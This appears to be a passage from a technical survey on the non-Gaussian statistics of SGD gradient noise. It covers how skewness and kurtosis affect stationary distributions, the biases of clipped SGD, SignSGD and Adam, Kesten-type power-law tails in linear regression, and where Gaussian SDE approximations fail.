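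Higher cumulants are easier to measure from single-example gradients than from batch gradients. Suppose a parameter's single-example gradients have an excess kurtosis of 100. At a batch size of 256, this falls to 0.39, and measuring it to within about 10% takes around 16,000 batches, or 80 passes through CIFAR-10. One pass that records each example's gradient separately gives the exact cumulants at the current parameters, and the cumulant rule then gives the values for every batch size, assuming draws with replacement. The parameters must stay fixed during the measurement, because changes in the strength of the noise would add kurtosis.

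The evidence on how the noise changes during training is better, at least for image classifiers. Panigrahi and colleagues found that noise at a batch size of 256 started out close to Gaussian and became non-Gaussian later. This is likely because the network learns most of the examples, whose gradients shrink to almost nothing, while a few difficult or mislabelled ones keep large gradients and so act like rare tokens.

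In a simple version of this, a fraction p of the examples have a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest have a gradient of zero. The gradient of a batch of B examples then has an excess kurtosis of (1/p − 3)/B. When only 1% of examples still have a nonzero gradient, the excess kurtosis is 3.0 at a batch size of 32, 0.38 at 256 and 0.02 at 4,096. A test with 1,000 batches would easily detect it at 32, would probably detect it at 256 and would miss it at 4,096, which matches what Panigrahi and colleagues saw late in training.

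## How skewness and kurtosis shift the average path of training

Gradient noise averages to zero at every point, however skewed it is. Ordinary SGD's update is linear in the gradient, so the average step from a given point is −η∇L whatever the noise's higher moments. Skewness and kurtosis can change the average path only through a nonlinearity in the loss or the update rule. The effect through the loss shrinks quickly as η/B falls. The effect through the update rule can be large, for example when an optimiser clips large gradients or keeps only their signs, and a smaller learning rate doesn't remove it.

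### The shape of the parameter distribution in a quadratic valley

Take the loss ½hx² and noise with the same distribution everywhere. The update is

x_{k+1} = (1 − ηh)x_k − ηξ_k.

With a quadratic loss, the average of x shrinks by the factor 1 − ηh at every step, for any noise with mean zero. The average position over a long run therefore converges exactly to the minimum, even though SGD never stops fluctuating, as Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) point out in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*.

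The noise does affect the shape of the fluctuations. After many steps, x settles into a stationary distribution, which a further step leaves unchanged. The new noise is independent of x_k, so their cumulants add. If K_m is the m-th cumulant of x, then

K_m = (1 − ηh)^m K_m + (−η)^m κ_m B^(1−m),

which gives

K_m = (−η)^m κ_m B^(1−m) / (1 − (1 − ηh)^m).

For small ηh, this agrees with the earlier continuous-time result, a skewness of about −0.94·√(ηh/B) times that of a single example's gradient. The sign is negative because SGD steps against the gradient. For Poisson noise with variance 1, shifted to have mean zero, the exact formula with η = 0.1 and h = 1 gives a skewness of −0.31 at B = 1 and −0.03 at B = 100.

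The exact formula also holds for large steps, unlike the continuous-time result. The table shows how much of the noise's skewness and excess kurtosis carries over to the parameter at a batch size of one. A batch size of B reduces the skewness by a factor of √B and the excess kurtosis by a factor of B.

| ηh | Parameter skewness / gradient skewness | Parameter excess kurtosis / gradient excess kurtosis |
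|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1.9 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

At ηh = 1, every step goes to the minimum and then adds fresh noise, so the parameter distribution is a mirror image of the noise. With larger steps, SGD overshoots, and the effect of an old noise term changes sign at every step. These alternating effects mostly cancel in the skewness but not in the kurtosis, because raising to the fourth power removes the sign. Near the edge of stability, where ηh is close to 2, very little skewness remains.

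### Averaging a non-quadratic loss over the fluctuations

In a non-quadratic valley, the average gradient over the fluctuations differs from the gradient at the average position. Let m be the average position. Expanding the loss around m and averaging gives

L(m) + ½K₂L″(m) + (1/6)K₃L‴(m) + (1/24)(K₄ + 3K₂²)L⁽⁴⁾(m) + …

The average position moves down the slope of this averaged loss, computed with the cumulants held fixed. The covariance multiplies second derivatives of the loss, the third cumulant third derivatives, and the fourth cumulant fourth derivatives.

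The first two terms are the effective loss of Schmid and Murray, who neglect both K₃ and terms of order K₂². Neglecting them together is consistent because K₃ and K₂² are both of order (η/B)². K₄ is smaller, of order (η/B)³. Skewness therefore contributes at the same order as the second correction from Gaussian noise, and kurtosis contributes one order higher.

To leading order, the average position settles at

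m = −K₂L‴/(2h),

measured from the minimum. If L‴ is positive, the valley's right wall is steeper than its left wall, so fluctuations to the right meet a stronger pull back and the average moves left. Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that this shift is proportional to η, up to an error of order η², for smooth losses whose curvature stays above a fixed positive value. In their expansion the parameter's third moment multiplies the fourth derivative of the loss and is itself of order η².

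An asymmetric loss valley skews the parameters even under Gaussian noise, so skewed parameters don't prove that the noise is skewed. For small steps, the asymmetry contributes about −L‴K₂²/h to the parameters' third cumulant, which is of the same order as the contribution from skewed noise.

A model that predicts counts, such as the number of calls to an office per minute, shows both effects. Its one parameter θ gives a predicted rate of e^θ. The standard loss for an observed count y is e^θ − yθ, with gradient e^θ − y. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the average loss is e^θ − θ, which is smallest at θ = 0. The gradient noise of a single fresh example is 1 − y at every θ, so it has variance 1 and skewness −1.

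For small steps, the skewed noise contributes +η²/(3B²) to the third cumulant of θ and the lopsided valley contributes −η²/(4B²), so the sum is slightly positive. A Gaussian model with the same covariance includes only the valley's contribution, so it gets the sign wrong. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the skewness of θ is about +0.1, whereas the Gaussian model gives about −0.2.

The average position is much less sensitive. The covariance shifts it by about −η/(4B), and the skewness of the noise changes this shift by only η²/(36B²). In the same example, the Gaussian model gives the wrong shape for the distribution but almost exactly the right average. The average θ is −0.0262 with the real noise and −0.0265 with Gaussian noise, a difference of about 1%. At B = 100 the difference is about 0.01%.

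Removing the effect of the covariance makes the effect of skewness easier to see. Dieuleveut and colleagues propose running SGD with learning rates η and 2η, averaging the positions in each run, and subtracting the 2η average from twice the η average. This cancels the shift proportional to η and leaves terms of order η². In the count model, the remaining error is 0.0024 with the real noise and 0.0029 with Gaussian noise, so skewness now changes the error by about a fifth.

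### Drift along a valley floor

In a valley with one minimum, the gradient pulls the parameters back, so a small push shifts them only slightly. Along a valley floor of zero-loss solutions, nothing pulls them back, and small pushes accumulate. The third cumulant therefore adds a second drift there, on top of the covariance drift described earlier.

Let y be the position across the valley and z the position along it, and suppose that near the floor the loss is

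½hy² + (1/6)c(z)y³.

The curvature h is the same everywhere, so the penalty on the Hessian trace doesn't favour any point on the floor. Only the lopsidedness c(z) varies. The average gradient along z is (1/6)c′(z) times the average of y³. Suppose that the noise acts only on y. Its skewness contributes K₃ ≈ −η²κ₃/(3hB²) to the average of y³, so z moves at the rate

c′(z) · η²κ₃/(18hB²)

per unit of training time. If κ₃ is positive, rare large gradients throw y far to the negative side, and z drifts towards places where the wall on that side is gentler. Skewness can thus produce an implicit preference among solutions with equal sharpness.

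Gaussian noise also causes a drift, but at a rate proportional to c(z)c′(z), which is zero wherever the valley is symmetric. This drift moves training towards more lopsided valleys of either orientation, while skewed noise moves it towards only one.

The drift from skewness is slow. With η = 0.1, h = 1, c′ = 1 and κ₃ = 1, moving a distance of one takes about 18,000 steps at B = 1 and 180 million at B = 100. For a given batch size, the number of steps scales as 1/η³, compared with 1/η² for the covariance drift. Strongly skewed gradients would shorten these times in proportion to κ₃, but the batch size would still have to be small for this drift to be comparable to the covariance drift.

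### How close the stationary distribution is to a Gaussian

*Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) gives a general bound on how far the stationary distribution can be from a Gaussian. Dividing the distance from the minimum by √η keeps the distribution's width about the same as η shrinks. The rescaled distribution differs from a Gaussian by at most a constant times √η in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the original units, the bound is of order η.

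This matches the cumulant calculation, where the skewness shrinks as √η. The theorem covers bounded noise and smooth losses with a single valley. The noise can depend on earlier steps, as long as the dependence fades quickly. An earlier bound for such noise had an extra factor of log(1/η).

To show that no better rate holds in general, Seo constructs noise that looks harmless at each single step. Let s_k be +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin toss at each step, and let the update add η times

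ξ_k = s_k(3 − s_{k−1})/2.

This noise takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, so it is symmetric and its third moment is zero. Its values at different steps are also uncorrelated. However, each value has size 1 if the previous value was positive and size 2 if it was negative. As a result, the average of ξ_k ξ_{k+1}² is −9/4.

In the cube of a sum of many such terms, each neighbouring pair contributes three times this average. The sum therefore gains a third cumulant of −27/4 per step, although each term alone has a third cumulant of zero. For the loss ½x² and η = 0.1, Seo's formulas give a stationary skewness of −0.47, whereas independent draws of the same four values would give a symmetric distribution. A histogram of the noise at fixed parameters, like those in the previous section, cannot show this kind of skewness.

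In ordinary training, steps depend on each other mainly because of shuffling. Shuffling makes the noise over a whole epoch cancel to first order in η, as shown earlier, so skewness can't build up from one epoch to the next. In a direction with curvature h, the effect of a noise term fades over about 1/(ηh) steps. Where this is much shorter than an epoch, independent draws are a reasonable model. For example, with 50,000 images and a batch size of 32, an epoch has about 1,560 steps, while for ηh = 0.1 the effect fades over about ten.

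The cancellation matters in much flatter directions. Seo's theorem doesn't directly apply to shuffled data, because the noise then repeats a fixed cycle of epochs. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives a different continuous limit, epoched Brownian motion, for random walks with finitely many distinct increments.

### Skewed noise from noise injection

*Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose hidden activations receive Gaussian noise at every training step. On average, the injected noise acts like a penalty added to the loss. The remainder is gradient noise with mean zero, which is present even when every batch contains the whole dataset. This noise does not come from mini-batch sampling, but it is useful for testing how skewed noise affects training.

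The gradient noise is skewed even though the injected noise is Gaussian, because computing a gradient multiplies noisy quantities together. Suppose a model multiplies its input, 1 + ε, by a single weight w and is trained with a squared loss to output 1. At w = 1 the gradient is ε(1 + ε) = ε + ε². If ε is Gaussian with variance 0.1, the gradient has mean 0.1, which is the effect of the penalty, and the noise around this mean has a skewness of about 1.6.

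Camuto and colleagues prove that adding noise to the activations gives gradient noise whose tails are no heavier than exponential. If the noise multiplies the activations, their bound allows heavier tails in deeper networks. All moments are finite in both cases, but Camuto and colleagues model the noise with a skewed α-stable distribution, which has infinite variance and overstates the probability of extreme values.

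They simulated this model on a loss with two valleys. The peaks of the stationary distribution moved away from the minima, slightly for α = 1.9 and much further for α = 1.1 when the noise was also strongly skewed. The peaks move because skewed noise with mean zero must balance rare large jumps in one direction with small pushes in the other. At maximal skewness, the bulk of a stable distribution lies roughly 6.3 widths from its mean for α = 1.1, but only about 0.16 widths for α = 1.9. The parameters therefore stay mostly on one side of a minimum, even when the gradient noise averages zero.

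In experiments by Camuto and colleagues, this noise made training worse. They trained a small network with full batches to fit a sum of sine waves. Averaging the loss over 16 draws of the injected noise at each step gave a lower training loss than using one draw. They then added artificial noise to the 16-draw gradients, fitting its distribution at each step to the noise from one draw. Stable noise reproduced the training curve of the one-draw network, while Gaussian noise gave a lower loss.

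This suggests that the shape of the noise caused part of the damage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, though, because the fitted distributions were one-dimensional and so ignored correlations between parameters. The stable noise also had infinite variance, so the two kinds of artificial noise didn't have equal covariance.

Convolutional networks trained with only the penalty did better on held-out images than networks trained with injected noise, both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The extra noise was therefore harmful overall. Training with only the penalty removes both the variance and the skewness of that noise, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

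### Clipping moves the resting point

Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradient before each update. With one parameter and a threshold c, it replaces any gradient above c with c and any gradient below −c with −c. Clipping protects training from extreme gradients, but it also makes the update nonlinear in the noise. The average step then depends on the noise's whole distribution, and changing the learning rate only scales that step.

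Take five training examples with targets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the loss ½(x − y)² for target y. The full loss has its minimum at the mean target, x = 1, where the single-example gradients are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4. With a batch size of one and a threshold of 2, the average clipped gradient for x between 0 and 2 is

(4x − 2)/5,

which is zero at x = 0.5. Clipped SGD therefore settles around 0.5 instead of 1, and the full loss there is 0.125 above its minimum.

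If the targets are instead 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the minimum is still at 1 and the noise variance is still 4, but clipped SGD settles around 1.5. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, it would settle around 1 in both cases, because clipping would remove the same amount from both sides. Clipped SGD thus reaches different solutions on two datasets with the same mean and variance, which ordinary SGD could not do on this quadratic loss.

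A smaller learning rate narrows the fluctuations around 0.5 but doesn't move their centre towards 1. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) shows the same behaviour in a one-parameter simulation with a deliberately biased gradient. Even a slight bias moved the point of convergence significantly, and smaller steps made the effect stronger.

A larger batch helps, because averaging makes extreme gradients rarer. When the batch gradient is clipped at 2, the resting point for the targets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 is 0.92 for a batch of two, 0.98 for four and almost exactly 1 for 16.

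### Sign updates depend on the whole noise distribution

SignSGD is the extreme case of this nonlinearity. It moves every parameter by exactly η, against the sign of its mini-batch gradient. Lion, a popular optimiser for language models, also uses signs, and Muon applies a similar operation to whole weight matrices.

For one parameter, let F(t) be the probability that the mini-batch noise is below t. The mini-batch gradient is negative when the noise is below −∇L, which has probability F(−∇L). The average sign is therefore 1 − 2F(−∇L), and the average movement per unit of training time is

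−(1 − 2F(−∇L)).

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* proves that, if the noise has a smooth density, an SDE with this drift is an order-1 weak approximation of SignSGD. At this order, the model needs only the mean gradient for ordinary SGD, but it needs the full distribution function F for SignSGD.

The drift is zero where the median of the mini-batch gradient is zero, whereas SGD on a quadratic loss settles where the mean is zero. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) treats SignSGD as a median-based method whose bias is the gap between the median and the mean. For the five targets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the two methods settle at the following points when steps are small.

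| Batch size B | SGD | SGD clipped at 2 | SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SignSGD's resting point moves irregularly because a small batch of these examples has only a few possible gradients. With smoother noise there is a simple rule. The median of a slightly skewed distribution differs from its mean by about κ₃/(6κ₂), with the opposite sign to the skewness. Applying the cumulant rule for batches, SignSGD settles where

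∇L ≈ κ₃/(6κ₂B).

This bias shrinks as 1/B and doesn't depend on η, while the effect of skewness on ordinary SGD shrinks as (η/B)². *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) finds the same 1/B scaling in a related method, which takes the median of gradients from many machines. Its error bound contains a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples on each machine, and the paper attributes this term to the skewness of the gradients.

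Some methods designed for heavy-tailed noise rule out the bias by assuming that the noise is symmetric. *Median Clipping for Zeroth-order Non-Smooth Convex Optimization and Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2024) uses this assumption to prove that its median estimate is unbiased. *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) allows infinite variance but also requires symmetric noise. The gradients of rare tokens in language models are strongly skewed, so they violate this assumption.

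### The speed of SignSGD under symmetric noise

If the noise is symmetric, SignSGD has the correct resting point, but the shape of the noise still affects how fast it gets there. Near a minimum the drift is approximately

−2p(0)∇L,

where p(0) is the probability density of the noise at zero. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the factor 2p(0) is 0.80/σ. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and an excess kurtosis of 3, it is 1.41/σ. With equal covariance, SignSGD therefore approaches the minimum 77% faster under Laplace noise. Far from the minimum the difference disappears. Once the gradient is more than about twice the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, nearly every sign is correct and the parameter moves at full speed.

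A distribution with infinite variance can still have an ordinary density at zero. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* considers Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 2 and infinite variance. Its factor is 0.71 divided by the width of the distribution, about 10% below that of a Gaussian with the same width. The comparison uses equal widths because the variances can't be equal. Extreme gradients do little harm to SignSGD because a gradient a thousand times larger than usual still moves the parameter by η.

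Taking the sign of the gradient also changes how the noise level affects the final fluctuations. With Gaussian noise, doubling σ quadruples the stationary variance of SGD but only about doubles that of SignSGD. However, noise slows SignSGD's approach to the minimum but not SGD's.

A batch of size B reduces σ by a factor of √B, which speeds up SignSGD near the minimum by the same factor. For the easier tasks in its regression model, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* uses this to derive a square-root scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by √B. It also shows that the noise slows each parameter in proportion to that parameter's noise level. If noisier directions are also more curved, this evens out learning speeds across directions. In language-model training, the resulting formula described the effect of batch size on the loss of sign-based optimisers better than the corresponding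 formula for SGD.

The main analysis in that paper assumes Gaussian noise. If the noise in each example were Laplace instead, the speed-up would be smaller than √B, because a larger batch also makes the noise more Gaussian, which lowers the factor from 1.41 towards 0.80.

### Momentum and Adam reduce the bias

Yu and colleagues prove that SignSGD converges under heavy-tailed noise without assuming that the noise is symmetric. They require only that the noise has a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. Over T steps, the average size of the gradient falls at least as fast as T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), which is T^(−1/4) for p = 2 and T^(−1/5) for p = 1.5.

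This seems to contradict the bias towards the median, but their version of SignSGD uses momentum. It takes the sign of a running average, in which each new gradient has weight 1 − β and the old average has weight β. In the theorem, β approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. The running average then has the same effect as a larger batch. At fixed parameters it multiplies κ₃/κ₂, and with it the bias, by

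(1 − β)(1 + β)/(1 + β + β²).

For β = 0.9 this factor is 0.07, so momentum removes 93% of the bias. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to SignSGD without momentum at a small, fixed batch size.

Yu and colleagues use their result to explain why Lion and Muon often beat AdamW, a standard optimiser, in language modelling. They note that the advantage shrinks in image tasks, where the noise has lighter tails. This fits their explanation, but language and image models also differ in other ways that could affect how well the optimisers perform.

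Adam, on which AdamW is based, is less nonlinear than SignSGD. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. An unusually large gradient enters both averages, so it also increases the number by which Adam divides it. This works like a mild form of clipping. If the noise isn't too heavy-tailed, a first-order expansion at fixed parameters shows that Adam settles where

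∇L ≈ ½ · (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂) · (skewness × standard deviation of the mini-batch noise).

Here β₁ and β₂ are the weights of the old values in the two averages. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the coefficient of the last bracket is 0.0005. With β₂ = 0.95, which shortens the memory of the squared gradients, it rises to 0.017. For SignSGD, the coefficient is 0.17 without momentum and 0.012 with a momentum of 0.9.

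## How noise that grows away from a minimum produces heavy tails

SGD can give a trained parameter power-law tails even when all the data are Gaussian. The gradient noise usually grows with distance from a minimum, so a run that has moved away can easily move further. The Gaussian SDE also has this effect, because its diffusion term varies with the parameters. Heavy-tailed parameters therefore do not prove that the gradient noise is non-Gaussian. Linear regression is simple enough to allow an exact comparison between the tails of SGD and those of the SDE.

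### Random factors in linear regression

Take the one-parameter linear regression of Ankirchner and Perko again, now with input a and target θ\*a + e, where the error e has variance σ². Let x = θ − θ\* be the distance from the best parameter. The loss on one example is ½(ax − e)², and its gradient is a²x − ae. With one fresh example per step, SGD follows

x_{k+1} = (1 − ηa_k²)x_k + ηa_k e_k.

The last term is additive noise, which has the same strength everywhere. The factor 1 − ηa² is also random, but it multiplies x, so its effect grows with distance from the minimum. This multiplicative noise arises because a², the curvature of the single-example loss, varies from example to example.

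A step moves x further from the minimum when a² is above 2/η, because it overshoots it by more than the original distance. This is the instability at curvature 2/η described earlier, but in the loss on one example instead of the full loss. If a is a standard Gaussian, this happens on 4.6% of steps at η = 0.5 and on about eight steps in a million at η = 0.1.

Occasional growth is enough to produce a power law. Suppose each step halves the distance with probability 0.8 and doubles it with probability 0.2. The chance that doublings ever outnumber halvings by one is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and the chance that they ever outnumber them by two is 1/16. Each doubling of the distance divides the probability by four, so the probability of a distance beyond t falls as t^(−2). With more general factors, log|x| follows a random walk with a downward drift. High values of log|x| are exponentially rare, so |x| has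 a power-law tail.

### The Kesten condition

Harry Kesten worked out the exponent for such processes in 1973. Let M be the random factor and suppose the probability of |x| > t is c·t^(−q) for large t. So far out, the additive noise hardly matters, and multiplying x by M changes this probability to c·E|M|^q·t^(−q). A settled distribution must stay the same after a step, so

E|M|^q = 1.

In the halving and doubling example, this reads 0.8·2^(−q) + 0.2·2^q = 1, with the solution q = 2. For regression the condition is

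E|1 − ηa²|^q = 1.

The result requires the factor M to sometimes exceed 1 in absolute value, the average of log|M| to be negative, and the additive noise to have lighter tails than the resulting power law. The solution q is then the tail index of x, so only moments below order q are finite.

For a standard Gaussian a, the averages of a², a⁴, a⁶ and a⁸ are 1, 3, 15 and 105. Hence

E(1 − ηa²)² = 1 − 2η + 3η²,

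E(1 − ηa²)⁴ = 1 − 4η + 18η² − 60η³ + 105η⁴.

The first expression is below 1 for η < 2/3, so the variance of x is finite at those learning rates. The second is below 1 for η < 0.383, so the fourth moment is finite there. For smaller η, the tail index is close to 1.80/η − 0.67, or about 17 at η = 0.1.

Even when its variance is infinite, x still settles into a distribution as long as the average of log|1 − ηa²| is negative, which holds up to η ≈ 2.42. At η = 0.8, the multiplicative factor shrinks a typical run's distance from the minimum by more than a third per step, but increases the average squared distance over all runs by 32% per step. A few runs with very large excursions cause all of this growth.

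### What the Gaussian SDE gets wrong

In this model the gradient noise has variance 2x² + σ², so the matching Gaussian SDE is

dX = −X dt + √(η(2X² + σ²)) dW.

For large |X|, the average of |X|^q changes at a rate of q[(q − 1)η − 1] times its current value. The rate is negative only for q below

1 + 1/η,

which is the tail index of the SDE. Its settled distribution is a rescaled Student's t distribution with 1 + 1/η degrees of freedom. The variance is finite for η < 1 and the fourth moment for η < 1/3.

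As before, comparing SGD with noisy gradient descent separates the error due to the continuous-time approximation from the error due to the noise's shape. Far from the minimum, each step of noisy gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − η + √2·ηg, where g is a standard Gaussian. The table shows the learning rate below which each moment is finite.

| Moment of x | SGD | Noisy gradient descent | Gaussian SDE |
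|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.383 | 0.358 | 0.333 |
| Sixth | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.200 |

The SDE's error in the variance comes entirely from treating time as continuous, as in the model by Ignashin and colleagues. The shape of the noise causes about half of the error in the fourth moment and most of the error in the sixth.

At small learning rates, Gaussian noise makes the tails heavier than SGD's. The curvature a² is never negative, so the multiplicative part of an SGD step can move x further from the minimum only by overshooting it. With Gaussian noise, this part pushes x outwards whenever g is above 0.71, which happens 24% of the time at any learning rate. The SDE's tail index is lower than SGD's, meaning its tails are heavier, for η below about 0.47, and higher above that. As η goes to zero, the SDE's index is too low by a factor of 1.8.

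This does not contradict the theorem by Li, Tai and E, because the theorem covers a fixed training time and the tail index describes the distribution as training time goes to infinity.

### Bounded inputs

If no example has a² above 2/η, no step can amplify the distance from the minimum, and SGD has no power-law tail, though the Gaussian SDE can still have one.

Suppose a² is 0 or 2 with equal probability, e is +1 or −1, and η = 0.5. When a² = 0, SGD leaves x unchanged. When a² = 2, the factor multiplying x is zero and x moves to +0.71 or −0.71, so |x| never exceeds 0.71 after the first such example. The matching SDE has noise variance x² + 1 and a tail index of 1 + 2/η = 5, so its fifth moment is infinite, and this heavy tail comes entirely from the Gaussian approximation.

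The same problem affects a more general result. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) proves that, in the Gaussian SDE for linear regression on a finite dataset, all moments are finite at any finite time, but sufficiently high moments of the settled distribution are infinite. The proof assumes that no parameter setting fits all the data, that there are at least twice as many examples as parameters, and that η is below 1/(3K), where K is the largest squared length of an input. With such a small η, each step of SGD on a single example multiplies the deviation along that example's input by a factor between 2/3 and 1. No step amplifies the deviation, so all moments of SGD itself stay finite.

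Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien also show that there is no tail if some parameter setting fits every example exactly. The drift and the noise both vanish at such a setting, and the SDE converges to one if η is small enough.

A real dataset has a largest input, so SGD on it produces an exact power-law tail only if the learning rate is high enough that a step on at least one example overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it. Among 50,000 standard Gaussian inputs, the largest a² is typically about 18, so SGD that keeps reusing these inputs has no power-law tail below η ≈ 0.11. Fresh Gaussian data would give one at every η.

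### Batch size, curvature and dimension

With many parameters, the random factor becomes a matrix, and the tail depends on long products of such matrices. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, analyse linear regression with d parameters and fresh Gaussian inputs that have the same variance h in every direction, so h is also the curvature of the loss. They prove that the tail index falls as η, h or d rises, and that it rises with the batch size. (For η, h and B the proof requires an index of at least 1.) The variance is finite below the learning rate

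2B / (h(d + B + 1)).

For d = B = h = 1 this gives 2/3, as before. With 100 parameters and h = 1, the limit is 0.02 for a batch of one, 0.18 for ten and 0.995 for 100. The squared length of an input is about hd, so for a batch of one the limit is roughly the learning rate at which a step on a typical example starts to overshoot. When d is much larger than B, the limit constrains only the ratio η/B. When B is much larger than d, it approaches 2/h, the stability limit of full-batch gradient descent.

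They also prove that the moment at the tail index, which is infinite in the stationary distribution, grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. The extreme tail therefore takes time to form and may not appear in a short training run.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues show that when the tail index is below 2, the average of the parameters over a long run, suitably rescaled, approaches an α-stable distribution. They take this as support for modelling SGD with a Lévy-driven SDE in that case. Stable distributions can thus appear in SGD even though the gradient noise at any fixed parameter value has only exponential tails.

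Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extend the idea to other losses and optimisers. They consider updates that shrink distances on average but have a positive probability of expanding all large distances. The settled distribution then lies between two power laws. The expansion condition is hard to meet when there are many parameters. In linear regression, for example, a batch smaller than the number of parameters leaves some directions unchanged, so the update can't expand distances in every direction. Their second result avoids this problem by requiring only that, at every position, the next step has a chance, bounded away from zero, of increasing the distance by some fixed percentage. However, it proves only that the tail falls more slowly than an exponential.

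Both results need random updates that keep growing with distance. This is natural for a squared loss, but with a cross-entropy loss and a linear classifier, the gradient of a single example stays bounded however large the parameters become, so the regression model can only be a local approximation. Yu and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues measured larger noise where the gradient or the distance was larger. Their measurements are consistent with multiplicative noise but don't show how far it extends.

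### An explicit formula from a Gaussian SDE

The results of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues give the index only as the solution of an equation. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, obtain explicit bounds by using a Gaussian SDE with the simplified noise covariance (2/B)·L·H, where H is the Hessian. Let h₁ be its largest eigenvalue. Without explicit regularisation, their bounds are

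1 + 2B/(ηh₁) − (h₂ + … + h_d)/h₁ ≤ tail index ≤ 1 + 2B/(ηh₁).

The lower bound holds if η is below 2B divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The bounds are close when one direction has most of the curvature. When 100 directions have equal curvature, they differ by 99.

With one parameter, both bounds equal 1 + 2B/(ηh). At B = h = 1 this is 1 + 2/η, whereas the exact covariance for Gaussian inputs gives 1 + 1/η. The simplified covariance omits a term that acts only along the full gradient. This halves the multiplicative noise when there is one parameter but matters much less when there are many.

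Jiao and Keller-Ressel tested the formula on synthetic data, on small images of handwritten digits and on random features of those images. For each they trained a linear model 1,000 times and recorded the final position along the most curved direction. Jiao and Keller-Ressel give these predictions for the tail index:

| Data | Parameters | Learning rate | Predicted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 200 | 0.015 | 3.56–3.61 |
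| Digits | 64 | 0.1 | 2.48–2.91 |
| Random features | 200 | 0.2 | 2.70–3.06 |

Student's t distributions fitted the results well, and the measured tails lay between those predicted by the two bounds. A statistical test rejected a fitted stable distribution in all three cases, as expected if the variance is finite. The second layer of a small neural network gave similar results.

This is good evidence against a stable distribution but weaker evidence for a true power law. In the synthetic dataset, the squared length of an input averages about 54, so η times the squared length averages about 0.8. Each input's 200 coordinates were drawn independently, so this product varies little between examples, and none should come near 2, where a step expands. SGD on that dataset should therefore have finite moments of every order. A t distribution can fit 1,000 results well and still give the wrong probability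 for much rarer ones.

### Tail indices measured in neural networks

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues first checked their theory on linear regression with 100 parameters. They ran SGD 1,600 times for each setting and averaged the parameters over the last 500 of 1,000 steps. The estimated tail index fell with η, rose with B and correlated closely with η/B. At high η/B it was below 1, which means that even the mean is undefined. With RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, nearly all estimates were close to 2, the value for a Gaussian.

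They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with batch sizes from 1 to 10, and an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the fully connected networks, the estimated index fell as η/B rose in every layer. In the convolutional network, it clearly fell in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 appeared Gaussian.

Training these networks thousands of times would have been impractical, so Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues treated all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one stable distribution. Similar pooling made the early estimates for gradient noise unreliable. The trend with η/B may still be real, but the estimated tail indices are not trustworthy.

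### When the higher moments at a minimum stay bounded

At a solution that fits every example, the additive noise is zero, so multiplicative noise determines whether a small deviation dies out. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) call such a minimum linearly stable of order k if the k-th moments of the deviation stay bounded in a linear approximation of SGD.

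Suppose the model has one parameter and a squared loss, and let a be the derivative of the model's output with respect to that parameter. Each batch multiplies the deviation from the minimum by 1 − S, where S = (η/B)Σa² over the batch. For even k, stability of the kth moment of the deviation requires E(1 − S)^k ≤ 1. The Kesten condition uses the same average, so a minimum is stable up to the order at which that average reaches 1.

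Stability limits the size of the example gradients. The k-th root of an average k-th power obeys the triangle inequality, so the root for S is at most the root for 1 plus the root for 1 − S, which is 2. All the terms in S are positive, so S^k is at least the sum of their k-th powers. Its average is therefore at least (η/B)^k · B · E a^(2k), and this gives

E a^(2k) ≤ 2^k B^(k−1) / η^k.

Ma and Ying prove this bound for each coordinate of a network's gradient. For k = 1, the bound limits the average curvature, and for k = 2, it limits how unevenly the examples contribute to that curvature. As k increases, the bound increasingly restricts the single most extreme example.

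Suppose 99 examples have a² = 1, one has a much larger a², and η = 0.1. Full-batch gradient descent is stable as long as the larger value is at most 1,901. For SGD with a batch size of one, the limit is 54 for stability of order 2, 34 for order 4, and 20, which is 2/η, for stability of all orders. Requiring stability at higher orders therefore excludes minima that the average curvature alone would allow.

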